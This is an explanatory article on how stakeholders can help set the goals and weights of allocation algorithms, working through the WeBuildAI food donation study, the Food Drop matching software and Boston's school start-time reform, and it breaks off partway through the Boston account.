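# Participatory methods for choosing the values an algorithm should optimise, and the limits of preference elicitation

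## What people decide when they choose an algorithm's values

Participatory methods for choosing an algorithm's values let the people affected by an automated decision help set its goals and weigh them against each other. The methods range from short questionnaires to votes and long meetings, and researchers have applied them to the allocation of scarce resources such as food donations, school places and donor organs. A computer can only optimise a quantity that somebody has already defined, and usually only a few of a system's stakeholders (the people who run it or live with its decisions) have had any part in defining it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that a small number of decision-makers still make many of the consequential choices in AI development. One of those choices is the training objective, where accuracy,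 safety, fairness and cost may compete.

### One donation, two pantries

Suppose that a grocery store has a van-load of surplus food and that two food pantries could take it. (The numbers are invented.) Pantry A serves a very poor neighbourhood 14 kilometres away, and pantry B a somewhat better-off one 4 kilometres away. A program scores each pantry from 0 to 10 on need. It also scores each from 0 to 10 on closeness, with 10 for a pantry next door and 0 for one 20 kilometres off. Pantry A gets 9 for need and 3 for closeness; pantry B gets 5 and 8. The program then computes, for each pantry,

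score = w × need + (1 − w) × closeness

and sends the van to the higher score. This formula is the program's objective function, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible (other programs make theirs as small as possible). The numbers w and 1 − w are the weights.

| Weight on need | Weight on closeness | Score of A | Score of B | Food goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 5.9 | A |
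| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 6.8 | B |

The winner changes at w = 5/9, or about 0.56, although the pantries themselves are the same in every row.

A weight is perhaps easiest to read as an exchange rate, which sets how much of one goal to give up for more of another. One point of closeness is worth 2 kilometres here, so a weight of 0.7 on need means that a volunteer should drive up to about 4.7 kilometres further for each extra point of need. At a weight of 0.4, the limit is about 1.3 kilometres. Pantry A is 10 kilometres further away and 4 points needier, or 2.5 kilometres per point, and people who disagree about the weights disagree about whether that trade-off is worth making. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so 7 and 3 would rank the pantries exactly as 0.7 and 0.3 do.

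Choosing equal weights still leaves a choice about the scales, because changing a scale changes the exchange rate between criteria even when the weights stay the same. If the closeness scale runs to 40 kilometres instead of 20, pantry A's closeness score rises to 6.5 and pantry B's to 9, and with equal weights A now wins by 7.75 to 7.

A weighted sum is also a simplification, because it holds the exchange rate between goals constant. A stakeholder who believes that no pantry should ever go a fortnight without a delivery cannot express that by changing w. A practical reason to accept this limit is that weighted sums keep the number of questions to what a person is willing to answer. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) considered people whose values could take any form, provided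 that more of a good thing never made an outcome worse. They proved that finding the best outcome for just two such people can, in the worst case, require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of goals.

### Why data alone does not supply the weights

People can use data to measure distance, estimate need and forecast how much food will spoil on the way. They can also use it to rule out options. A third pantry that scored 4 for need and 7 for closeness would lose to pantry B on both counts, so no pair of positive weights could select it. More measurement would describe the trade-off between A and B more precisely, but it would not settle which to choose.

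Statisticians have methods for finding weights, but they fail here because they need a recorded outcome to predict. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Dawes described how regression finds the weights on test scores and grades that best predict how a university's faculty will later rate its students. No record exists of which pantry was the right one for a donation. An analyst could fit the formula to past deliveries instead, but this would recover the weights that dispatchers had been using, and people would still have to decide whether to keep those. In *WeBuildAI*, a 2019 study of a food donation service, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues state that efficiency and fairness have no fundamentally right balance that optimisation alone could find. They add that even people who fully agree on a principle tend to disagree about the metrics and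 thresholds that turn it into code.

Dawes describes how two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated the factual questions in a policy dispute from the value judgments. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties and minority groups objected. Each side argued for or against particular bullets and brought in ballistics experts. Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should accomplish, and they named three criteria: stopping an armed person from firing back, a low chance of serious injury, and a low chance of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each criterion. Eight remained after excluding any that another bullet beat outright. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers proposed equal ones, and the city council accepted the bullet with the highest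 score. It was better than the existing bullet both at stopping a shooter and at limiting injury, which must have made agreement easier. The equal weights still involved a value judgment, because the two kinds of harm rose and fell almost together, and counting each once gave harm roughly twice the weight of stopping power.

Dawes argues that choosing the right variables and adding them up matters more than setting precise weights, since quite different weights often produce nearly the same ranking. If two factors are unrelated, a score that counts the first double still correlates at 0.80 with one that counts the second double. But he limits the claim to factors that do not conflict, and disputes over allocation are mostly about conflicting factors. Once the clearly worse options are removed, any remaining option that does better on one of two goals does worse on the other. Weights therefore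 deserve attention roughly in proportion to how far the goals conflict. His point about choosing variables holds either way, because a factor left out of the formula has a weight of zero.

### Eliciting, combining and deliberating

Preference elicitation means asking people structured questions to infer what they want and how much they want it. Few people could state their own w, but most can say which pantry they would choose. If the weighted sum describes a person's preferences, picking A over B implies that their weight on need is above 0.56. The same person might then choose between a pantry with 6 for need and 3 for closeness and another with 4 and 9. If they choose the closer pantry, their weight on need is below 0.75. Each pairwise comparison rules out part of the range, and a well-chosen sequence narrows it quickly.

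Aggregation turns many people's answers into one ranking, one set of weights or one decision. Suppose a pantry manager, a staff member and a volunteer give need weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Their average is about 0.57, just above the tipping point, so the food goes to A. If the three vote on the delivery instead, B wins by two to one. Both procedures are reasonable, so choosing between them is a further decision about values, which participants may never see.

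Deliberation is structured discussion in which participants hear information and each other's reasons before they decide. The manager might mention that B has no refrigerator, or the volunteer might ask why the van cannot stop at both pantries. Such comments may change someone's weights, but they can also add a factor to the formula or an option to the list, which averaging answers would not do. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) traces the theory of deliberation to dissatisfaction with mechanical aggregation. Proponents of deliberation objected that polls and rankings ignore how people learn and change their minds.

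A full project runs in roughly this order. The organisers fix the scope, meaning which decisions are open and which factors and options the participants may consider. They choose the participants, ask them questions and check the answers, for instance by repeating a question or testing whether the inferred weights predict choices that the analysts had set aside. They combine the results, and participants discuss them. Finally, whoever runs the system decides whether to put the values into force. Discussion has to come much earlier if participants are to influence which factors enter the formula. Fixing the scope constrains all the later steps, and organisers often do it themselves. Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most of the projects consulted people on discrete parameters of a system and left the main design decisions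 to others.

### Reasons for taking part, and where the idea came from

The case for involving stakeholders rests mainly on legitimacy, local knowledge and acceptance. People have better reason to support a rule if they helped make it. They also know things about their own needs that designers do not, and they may resist a system that ignores those needs. Lee and colleagues cite a program for scheduling school start times in Boston. It was meant to reduce racial disparities, but the city never adopted it because of strong community opposition. These reasons can lead people to judge a consultation differently. An organiser who wants only acceptance may be content with one that changes nothing, but someone who thinks that people have a right to a say in what governs them will want to know what it changed.

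Similar reasons appear in the Scandinavian literature on participatory design, the practice of involving future users in designing the technology they will work with. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, trace the practice to a debate around 1960 about work and democracy, which led to a joint programme of Norway's trade union and employers' federations. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union ran the first project on computing from 1971 to 1973. It produced technology agreements, textbooks and training for workers, and Swedish and Danish projects came soon after. Bjerknes and Bratteteig also argue that a celebrated 1980s project, which designed newspaper software with skilled graphical workers, advanced that group at the expense of the women who typed up the journalists' copy. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, propose reviving this tradition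 for AI, chiefly for systems that communities adapt from large existing models, because training a large model costs more than any community could raise.

The mathematics of combining opinions is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry credits Condorcet and Borda with pioneering the formal study of voting in the 18th century. Kenneth Arrow founded the modern field in the 20th century when he proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy five conditions that each look reasonable. Decision analysis, developed in the 1960s and 1970s by researchers such as Howard Raiffa and Ralph Keeney, added the practice of splitting a hard choice into separate goals and asking people how much weight to give each. The Denver study is closely related to this work.

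These lines of work met in the late 2010s, as algorithms took on more public functions. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argued that human supervision of a machine is enough when everyone shares the goal, as with an autopilot landing a plane. When the goals are in dispute, he wrote, society has to settle the trade-offs between values and agree on who benefits and who bears the burdens. He compared this to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would end road accidents but make driving useless, so regulators look for a balance that the public will accept and adjust it as they learn. Rahwan thought that algorithms would make such balances harder to find, because subtle design choices can shift risk from one group to another without anyone setting a visible number.

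### Three assumptions

Within a few years researchers had built systems that collected people's preferences and computed a policy from them. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, drawing on San Francisco's system for assigning pupils to schools, identified three assumptions in designs of this kind:

1. Each person has inherent, fixed preferences over the available options.
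2. Those preferences capture all of the person's relevant values, needs and goals.
3. Some aggregate of the preferences reflects what is best for the group.

Each assumption can be used to test any participatory method. In the pantry example, the first assumption fails if the volunteer picks A on Monday and B on Thursday without learning anything new, or had no view before being asked and made one up. A computed weight of 0.4 would then describe little more than one afternoon's answers. The second fails if the manager of pantry A answers every comparison accurately, but the answers leave out the most important thing the manager knows, which is that the neighbourhood needs its own grocery store.

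Disagreement alone does not make the third fail, since aggregation exists to deal with disagreement. If most participants live near donors and prefer short drives, a rule that satisfies as many of them as possible could send nearly all the food to the better-off side of town every week, even with every preference recorded and counted correctly. Whether that outcome is best for the group depends on a view about fair shares, which counting preferences does not provide.

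Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting and combining people's preferences can build trust where stakeholders have fairly equal power and access to resources. They have doubts about using this approach in settings like school assignment, where the stakes are high for every family and some have far more time than others to study the options.

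## A full example: the WeBuildAI framework and a food donation algorithm

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh that passes surplus food from shops, caterers and universities to pantries, shelters and housing authorities. A donor calls, an employee known as a dispatcher chooses a recipient, and a volunteer drives the food there. When Lee and colleagues studied the service, a dispatcher could face more than 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, though nobody had planned this. *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017) reported that food often went to organisations that the coordinator happened to remember or that reliably answered the phone.

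The organisation hoped that an algorithm would lighten the dispatchers' work and spread the food more evenly, but its staff were unsure how to weigh need against distance. The trade-off resembled the one between the two pantries. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor neighbourhoods may mean longer drives and more effort to find volunteers. Lee and colleagues worked on the question for a year with the people involved. Their framework, WeBuildAI, builds a small statistical model of each participant's judgement and then uses all the models to vote on every donation. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) call the general approach virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. Stakeholders answer a batch of questions once, and their answers influence every later decision without their having to vote each time.

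### Factors and participants

The factors came from the 2017 interviews with 31 people, including donors, volunteers, five clients of a food pantry and members of the public. The interviewers showed them handouts of three possible rules: send the food to the nearest recipient, draw a recipient at random, or draw at random with better odds for those in greater need. Participants could pick a rule, combine them or invent their own, and they also ranked possible measures of need. Lee and colleagues later kept the factors that participants mentioned most often and that had reliable data.

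| Factor | How the study measured it |
|---|---|
| Travel time | Expected minutes from donor to recipient, from 0 to 60 or more |
| Recipient size | Clients served each month, from 0 to 1,000 |
| Food access | Access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood: normal, low or extremely low |
| Income level | Median household income in that neighbourhood |
| Poverty rate | Share of its residents below the federal poverty line, from 0 to 60% |
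| Last donation | Weeks since the recipient last got a donation, from 1 to 12, or never |
| Total donations | Donations received in the past three months, from 0 to 12 |
| Donation type | Common (bread, produce) or uncommon (meat, dairy, prepared food) |

This selection excluded some considerations before participants built their models. Interviewees had cared about how fast an organisation could hand out its food, for instance, but that is not among the eight factors. The researchers deliberately left out the type of organisation and its address, because these might hint at the clients' race, gender or age and invite prejudiced answers. This was a sensible precaution, but it also removed a distinction that could matter to participants. One worked for an animal shelter and another for an after-school programme, and anyone who thought that children should come before animals could not build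 that into a model.

To find participants, 412 Food Rescue emailed its contact list, and the researchers answered replies in the order they came, checking for a mix of backgrounds. They recruited eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers, six donors and the three employees who oversaw matching, for a total of 23, counting a couple who took part together as one participant. Participants received $10 an hour. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions, including all three employees but only two of the donors. The others dropped out when their jobs or schedules changed.

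All but one of the participants were white, which Lee and colleagues attribute to recruiting volunteers from a largely white pool. Of the 16 who answered a survey about themselves, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. The clients who eat the food did not take part. The researchers explain that clients rarely know how the food reaches them, and that 412 Food Rescue did not have their contact details, for privacy reasons. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Five clients had given interviews in 2017, so clients had some influence over the list of factors, but they had none over the weights.

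### Learning a model from comparisons

In the first session, a web application generated two imaginary recipients with random values for each factor, and the participant chose which one should get the donation. Participants answered 40 to 50 such questions in an hour, thinking aloud as they went. The researchers then fitted a random utility model to each person's answers. A model of this kind assumes that a person gives each option a score plus some random noise and picks the option with the higher total. For a recipient x, the total is

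U(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₇x₇ + ε

Here x₁ to x₇ are the recipient's values on the seven factors that describe recipients, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The β's are the participant's weights and ε is the noise. The weighted sum without the noise is the recipient's average score, μ(x). The score represents how much good the participant thinks a donation would do, not how much the participant would benefit. Donation type describes the food, so participants who took it into account got two models, one for common donations and one for uncommon ones.

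Lee and colleagues used the Thurstone-Mosteller version of the model, in which the noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of the framework's designers, sets the variance of each noise term at 1/2. The difference between two independent noise terms then has a variance of 1, which gives a simple formula for the chance of choosing A over B:

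P(A over B) = Φ(μ(A) − μ(B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It equals 0.5 when the two average scores are the same and approaches 1 as A's average score rises further above the other. The following example uses invented numbers and only three of the factors.

| Factor | Weight | Recipient A | Recipient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | −2.0 | 30 minutes = 0.50 | 12 minutes = 0.20 |
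| Poverty rate | 1.5 | 42% = 0.70 | 12% = 0.20 |
| Last donation | 1.0 | 9 weeks = 0.75 | 3 weeks = 0.25 |
| Average score | | −1.00 + 1.05 + 0.75 = 0.80 | −0.40 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.15 |

The difference is 0.65, and Φ(0.65) is about 0.74, so a participant with these weights would choose A about three times in four. Fitting reverses this calculation to find the weights from a participant's answers. A computer starts with arbitrary weights, calculates how probable they make those answers, and adjusts the weights in small steps until the answers are as probable as possible. If the participant had chosen B, which has only a 26% chance under these weights, the adjustment would give more weight to travel time.

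Doubling all three weights would leave A ahead but raise the chance that the person chooses it to 90%. The ratios between the weights determine which recipient ranks higher, as they did in the pantry example. The weights' overall size reflects how predictable the person's answers are, so someone who answers erratically ends up with small weights.

The researchers set aside 14% of the answers to test different models. Models with simple linear scores did better than curved models, decision trees and neural networks, and were also the easiest to explain to participants. However, Kahng (2021), another of the designers, notes in the thesis *Computational Perspectives on Democracy* that several participants liked medium-sized recipients best, because one carload of food suits them. A linear score can only rise or fall with size, so a person with this view may appear to hardly care about size.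 Curved models can represent this preference, but they have more weights, and a hundred or so answers per person were too few to estimate them well.

Kahng also regrets that participants had to pick one of the two recipients. He thinks letting them mark a preference as strong, weak or absent would have made the task easier and the answers more consistent. Robertson and Salehi question the assumptions behind a group of methods that includes WeBuildAI, for reasons broader than the format of its questions.

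### Writing the rules by hand

In a second session of about an hour, participants wrote their own scoring rules. They used printed cards and notes to give points to different values of each factor, on whatever scale they liked (the instructions used examples from 0 to 30). The recipient with the most points would get the food. Participants tried their rules on three to five pairs of recipients and changed them where they disliked the result. These rules could contain steps and exceptions that a linear model can only approximate, such as extra points for any organisation that had waited more than a month.

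Participants were meant to use each exercise to correct their answers in the other. One volunteer noticed that they had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, decided while writing a rule that size should not matter, and then used new comparisons to test that principle. Lee and colleagues connect this process with reflective equilibrium, the philosophers' term for adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 comparisons after writing their rules, so that the researchers could retrain these participants' learned models.

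### Choosing between the two models

Before the third session, participants answered the same 50 new comparisons, and the researchers counted how often each model predicted the answer. Fourteen people completed this test. In the table, D stands for donor, F for food rescue staff, R for recipient organisation and V for volunteer.

| Participant | Learned model | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| D2 | 86% | 68% |
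| D4 | 78% | 68% |
| F2 | 92% | 68% |
| F3 | 92% | 86% |
| R1 | 90% | 80% |
| R2 | 90% | 76% |
| R3 | 78% | 70% |
| R5 | 94% | 92% |
| R7 | 74% | 74% |
| V1 | 90% | 76% |
| V3 | 92% | 82% |
| V4 | 78% | 82% |
| V5 | 56% | 80% |
| V6 | 68% | 88% |

On average, the learned models predicted 83% of participants' answers correctly and the hand-written rules 78%. For participant V5, the learned model predicted 28 of 50 answers, hardly better than chance, while V5's own rules predicted 40. Lee and colleagues observed that accuracy was low when people said they had applied their rules inconsistently. The comparison somewhat favoured the learned models. Many participants had supplied the training data after writing their rules, so these models reflected more recent thinking, and the test used the same kind of question as the training.

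A researcher then showed each participant graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y, and went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Of the 15 people who finished, ten chose the learned model and five their own rules. Four of those five said their rules were better at including what mattered to them and excluding what did not. Some participants rejected patterns in their learned models, such as a steady bonus for larger organisations.

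The fifth was R2, who ran a shelter and food pantry. He chose his own rules, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90% of them. He trusted neither the model nor the answers behind it, because he believed a policy should start from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. Higher accuracy probably would not have changed his mind, since it would only mean that the model better reproduced the judgments about pairs that he did not trust.

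F3, an employee who made allocation decisions, had a similar conflict and settled it the other way. The comparisons reminded her of daily operations, and the model she trained on them weighted practical factors such as travel time heavily. When she wrote rules, she favoured income and poverty. She liked the rules as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking, but she chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules leads people to think abstractly and idealistically, while comparisons bring real organisations and constraints to mind. If so, a project that uses only one format partly determines the answer by choosing that format. Offering both let F3 see the difference and decide for herself, though her decision still depended on whether she was thinking of the organisation as it was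 or as she would like it to be.

### Turning 23 models into one ranking

When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. With m options, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. Lee and colleagues illustrate the rule with two voters and three options:

| | Ranking | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c |
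|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | b, c, a | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The final order is b, a, c. Option b wins because neither voter puts it last. The researchers chose this rule partly because it is simple and partly because Kahng and colleagues proved that moderate errors in predicting people's rankings are unlikely to swap two options whose true scores are far apart. The rule counts only the order of the options, so an erratic participant, whose model has small weights, has as much influence as a consistent one.

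The researchers also asked whether every group should have the same influence. They asked five participants at a workshop and the others in later interviews, and avoided the words "democratic" and "equal" when explaining the method. All but one thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the staff of 412 Food Rescue, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The donors also put themselves last or tied for last. Participants reasoned that the staff know the whole operation, while donors have no further part in it once the food leaves the building.

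The members of each group share its votes equally, so a staff member has about 15 of the 100 votes, a recipient organisation 3, a volunteer just over 3 and a donor just under 2. These weights can change who gets the food. Suppose every model from the staff and recipient organisations ranks three options a, b, c, and every model from the volunteers and donors ranks them b, c, a.

| | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Winner |
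|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' group weights (70 votes against 30) | 140 | 130 | 30 | a |
| One vote per participant (11 votes against 12) | 22 | 35 | 12 | b |

With one vote each, the three employees would have had 13% of the total. The weighting more than tripled their share, which seems odd for a project that began because the organisation's own decisions were so uneven. It may still be right, since the staff have to make the service work. But the people who set the weights were all either recruited through the organisation's mailing list or employed by it, and the pantry clients, who might have disagreed, had no say. The concentration of votes also magnifies the effect of the question format. When F3 chose the model that stressed travel time over the rules that stressed poverty, she moved about 15% of the vote.

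Participants mostly liked the Borda count, and some said it gave every organisation a score or was democratic. Three of them had trouble thinking of an alternative, so their approval may be weak evidence that they preferred it to other voting rules. Kahng adds that it is unclear whether the staff liked the Borda count or simply a well-designed screen.

A participant from a recipient organisation could also gain by slanting their answers, for example by favouring organisations of a similar size. Lee and colleagues think this is unlikely to succeed, because each model feeds into many decisions that nobody can foresee, but they say this needs testing in real use. Their argument is stronger against attempts to win a particular donation than against a steady slant, which would help a little every time.

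### What the dispatcher sees

The votes produce a recommendation, and a human dispatcher makes the decision. The researchers built the dispatcher's screen into the customer management software that 412 Food Rescue already used. It takes about five seconds to list the twelve highest-ranked organisations for a donation, with three kinds of explanation. The screen highlights any factor on which an organisation is in the top 10% of recipients, such as a very high poverty rate. It shows the organisation's Borda score next to the highest possible score, which an organisation would get only if every model ranked it first. It also gives the organisation's average rank within each stakeholder group, so the dispatcher can see whether, for example, volunteers would have chosen differently from staff.

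In the fourth session, participants tried the screen on a researcher's laptop. Nearly all were glad that a person would make the final decision, since dispatchers know things that aren't in the database. F3 gave the example of an organisation that loves peaches because its people make peach pies. Seven participants asked to see each group's first choice, because it was often missing from the top twelve. This happens because the Borda count favours options that many voters rank fairly high over options that one group ranks first.

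The researchers also showed participants the average model for each group. All the groups had distance among their top three factors and favoured needier recipients. They differed mainly in how they balanced the factors. The staff stressed travel time and the last donation, while the other groups weighted everything except size fairly evenly. The staff learned that volunteers' priorities varied. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, and one employee wondered whether she had been hearing only from those who complained. The employees also found that they disagreed among themselves about poverty, income and whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations.

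Participants said that taking part made both the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer, but they had stayed with the project for a year and were interviewed by the researchers who had built the system. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, and that kind of trust would be hard to extend to thousands of people. Openness could also reduce trust. One volunteer, V6, trusted 412 Food Rescue less after seeing how little weight the staff gave to poverty, income and food access, although she still called the algorithm fair.

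### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the combined model on 1,760 donations that 412 Food Rescue had handled between March and August 2018. The database had 380 eligible recipients. For each donation, the researchers excluded any that did not take that type of food or would not be open long enough that day. They then compared the algorithm's choices with the dispatchers'.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
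|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per recipient | 68 | 42 |
| Median number of donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median trip | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' neighbourhoods | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median income in recipients' neighbourhoods | $42,255 | $40,275 |

The Gini index measures inequality. It is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all. Choosing a recipient at random gave an index of 32, which is probably close to the lowest that opening hours and food types allow, so the algorithm removed most of the avoidable inequality in the dispatchers' allocations. The half of recipients that got the fewest donations received about 20% of the total, up from about 5%. Lee and colleagues also found a small shift in donations towards neighbourhoods with poor access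 to fresh food.

The algorithm both reached poorer neighbourhoods and shortened the typical trip. The staff had feared having to trade one for the other, but the dispatchers, working from memory and under time pressure, had left room to improve both. This makes the result useful to 412 Food Rescue but a weak test of participation. Where both goals can improve together, many different sets of weights will do better than current practice, including equal weights or a set the researchers made up. Lee and colleagues compared their algorithm only with the dispatchers and with chance, so the figures cannot show whether asking stakeholders improved the allocation. Almost any formula that gives points to recipients who have waited a long time would produce part of the gain in equality.

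The simulation was also easier than the real job because it left out part of the dispatchers' work. They had to find an organisation that would answer the phone and accept the food, and then a volunteer willing to drive it there. The researchers screened recipients for opening hours and food type, but a recipient that looks neglected in the records may have been turning food down because its refrigerator was full. An algorithm that offered it more food would look fairer in a simulation than it would be in practice.

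### What happened afterwards

The 23 models do not seem to have gone into daily use. Lee and colleagues said their next step was a field trial, Kahng was still describing it that way in 2021, and Procaccia's 2026 lecture on the project presents the results from 2019. The collaboration did lead to a simpler tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which is listed among the 2024 updates to Food Rescue Hero, the software platform on which 412 Food Rescue and similar organisations run their deliveries. The tool came out of work by the platform's team with Min Kyung Lee and another researcher, Jonathan Lynn, to identify the information that matters most in choosing a recipient.

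According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, when a dispatcher enters a donation, the software removes organisations that are closed or cannot take that food. It then ranks the rest, moving up those that are near the donor or have not had a donation for a while. The company's description includes no personal models, group weights or votes. The ranking leaves out poverty and food insecurity, because areas measure food insecurity inconsistently and a ranking that relied on it would work well for some partner organisations and badly for others. All the stakeholder groups in the study had favoured recipients in greater need, but the tool dispatchers received keeps distance and waiting time, the staff's main concerns.

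The lead dispatch coordinator at 412 Food Rescue says that Suggested Nonprofits has helped to spread donations to newer and underserved organisations and to train new employees. Writing for the platform in *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge reports that deliveries have doubled since the launch at the quarter of sites that had been getting the fewest. She gives no comparison group, and some of the increase might have happened anyway, because sites selected for unusually low counts tend to rise towards the average. Ridge also defends leaving the decision to dispatchers, who know, for instance, that a shelter is crowded because of the rain, or that a manager collects her daughter from school at half past two on Tuesdays.

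Another of the framework's designers, Alexandros Psomas, later automated the decision completely in a different programme, Food Drop, which the Indy Hunger Network runs in Indiana. Food Drop finds food banks for truckloads of food that a buyer has rejected. An employee used to match loads to food banks by hand, and a small share of the food banks received most of the food. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes the replacement, which went live in April 2024. The software finds the food bank nearest to the driver's starting point and the one nearest to the destination, then offers the load to whichever has received less food per person served.

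Mertzanidis and colleagues defined fairness and efficiency mathematically, without asking drivers or food banks to compare cases, and looked for an algorithm that did well on both. An algorithm is efficient if no driver travels more than a fixed multiple of the shortest route that passes through a food bank. It is fair if every food bank receives nearly the same total amount of food per person it serves. The researchers proved that no algorithm can guarantee a multiple below three with any worthwhile degree of fairness, and that theirs achieves three with nearly equal shares once enough loads have arrived. In a simulation of Indiana, drivers travelled on average only 12% further than their shortest route.

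The method has no weights to elicit, but its definitions contain the kind of value judgments that stakeholders made in WeBuildAI. Under these definitions, every food-insecure person counts equally, however poor, and a long detour is acceptable if it stays within the multiple. Food banks can still refuse any load. If one does, the software offers the food to another, and after the fifth refusal a person takes over.

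## Deciding what is open to decision and who takes part

Participatory projects can give people a say over very different things. Food Drop lets food banks refuse a load, while WeBuildAI let stakeholders weigh factors from a list the researchers had drawn up. Organisers can ask people whether to build a system at all, which goals and data it should use, how much each goal should count, which overall results they would accept, or what to do in individual cases.

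### Five levels of decision

School start times are a useful example because the choices for different schools depend on one another. A bus that drops off pupils at one school at 7:30 can then serve another that opens at 8:30, so a district that staggers its start times needs fewer buses.

| Level | A question for participants | What the organisers have already fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the system | Should a program propose new start times at all? | Perhaps only the budget and the legal limits |
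| Goals and data | Should teenagers' sleep count? How should we measure disruption to families? | That there will be a program |
| Weights | How many extra buses are later high school starts worth? | The goals and the ways of measuring them |
| Overall results | Which of these four citywide timetables would you accept? | The timetables on offer |
| Single cases | Should this school open at 7:30 or 8:30? | The two options and the facts shown about them |

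Most parents could immediately answer the question about a single school, but few could say how many buses an hour of sleep is worth. The easier questions, however, leave organisers more to decide beforehand. Answers about single cases can still have wide effects when analysts infer weights from them, as they did in WeBuildAI. People can also see consequences in a complete timetable that they cannot see in a list of goals. Someone who favours later high school start times and lower costs may reconsider after learning that their six-year-old would have to be in class by 7:15.

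In 2024 San Francisco's school district planned to use a composite score in deciding which schools to close or merge. It ran an online survey asking the public how important each factor should be, but opened only these weights to public input. Parents for Public Schools of San Francisco's *Data Talk*, written from the parents' side, calls the search for such a formula misguided and reports wide criticism of the survey as abstract and confusing. A question about weights gives people no way to object to the score itself. *Optimization meets participation* proposes an iterative process for drawing school zones in the same city. Stakeholders state their goals and constraints, see maps that meet them, and then revise the goals.

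### Boston's school start times

Boston had last set a policy on school start times in 1990. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) recounts that the district divided its schools into three tiers, opening at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and promised to rotate them every five years, but never did. By 2017, elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to open later, and poorer high school students tended to start earlier than others, although medical research had linked early starts to worse health and learning in teenagers. Buses took up more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget.

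Bertsimas and his two doctoral students at MIT won the district's contest for bus-routing software, and their routes let the district take 50 buses off the road. They then extended the software to start times. Its objective function adds up penalties for placing each school at each possible time, multiplied by weights the district chooses. The penalties can cover bus costs, early high school starts, late finishes for young children, parents' dislike of a time, or any change from the current one. Ito writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the team tried to let teenagers sleep longer, get young children home before dark, put special education first and make the times fairer to poorer families, all without raising the budget.

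Before settling on these goals, the district asked parents and staff to rate start times at 15-minute intervals from 7:00 to 9:30, on a scale from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like). Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the city's School Committee, reports answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff. Respondents liked 8:00 to 8:30 best, but there was no consensus. At one large elementary school with 76 respondents, each start time had at least one parent who liked it and at least one who disliked it.

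The researchers turned the ratings into a preference score that the software could maximise. The district decided not to maximise it, arguing that any start time would have supporters and critics at every school. But that disagreement does not make all times equally unpopular, and 8:15 would presumably have upset fewer people than 7:15. Cost was the better reason, since Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that even a slight rise in the score would add heavily to bus costs. The ratings did not cover that trade-off. They also did not show whether a parent who gave 7:15 the lowest mark would accept it so that teenagers could sleep, or how that parent would cope with a move from 9:30 to 7:15 in a single year.

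In December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved the reform, and the district published the new times, to start the following autumn. The law professor Ellen Goodman gives the fullest account of what followed in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). The plan would have changed the start time of 84% of schools. About 54% of the students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9, the most popular hour. Under the old times, the highest share was 39%, among white students. But according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*, 17 schools, most of them for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier, and five at least two hours later.

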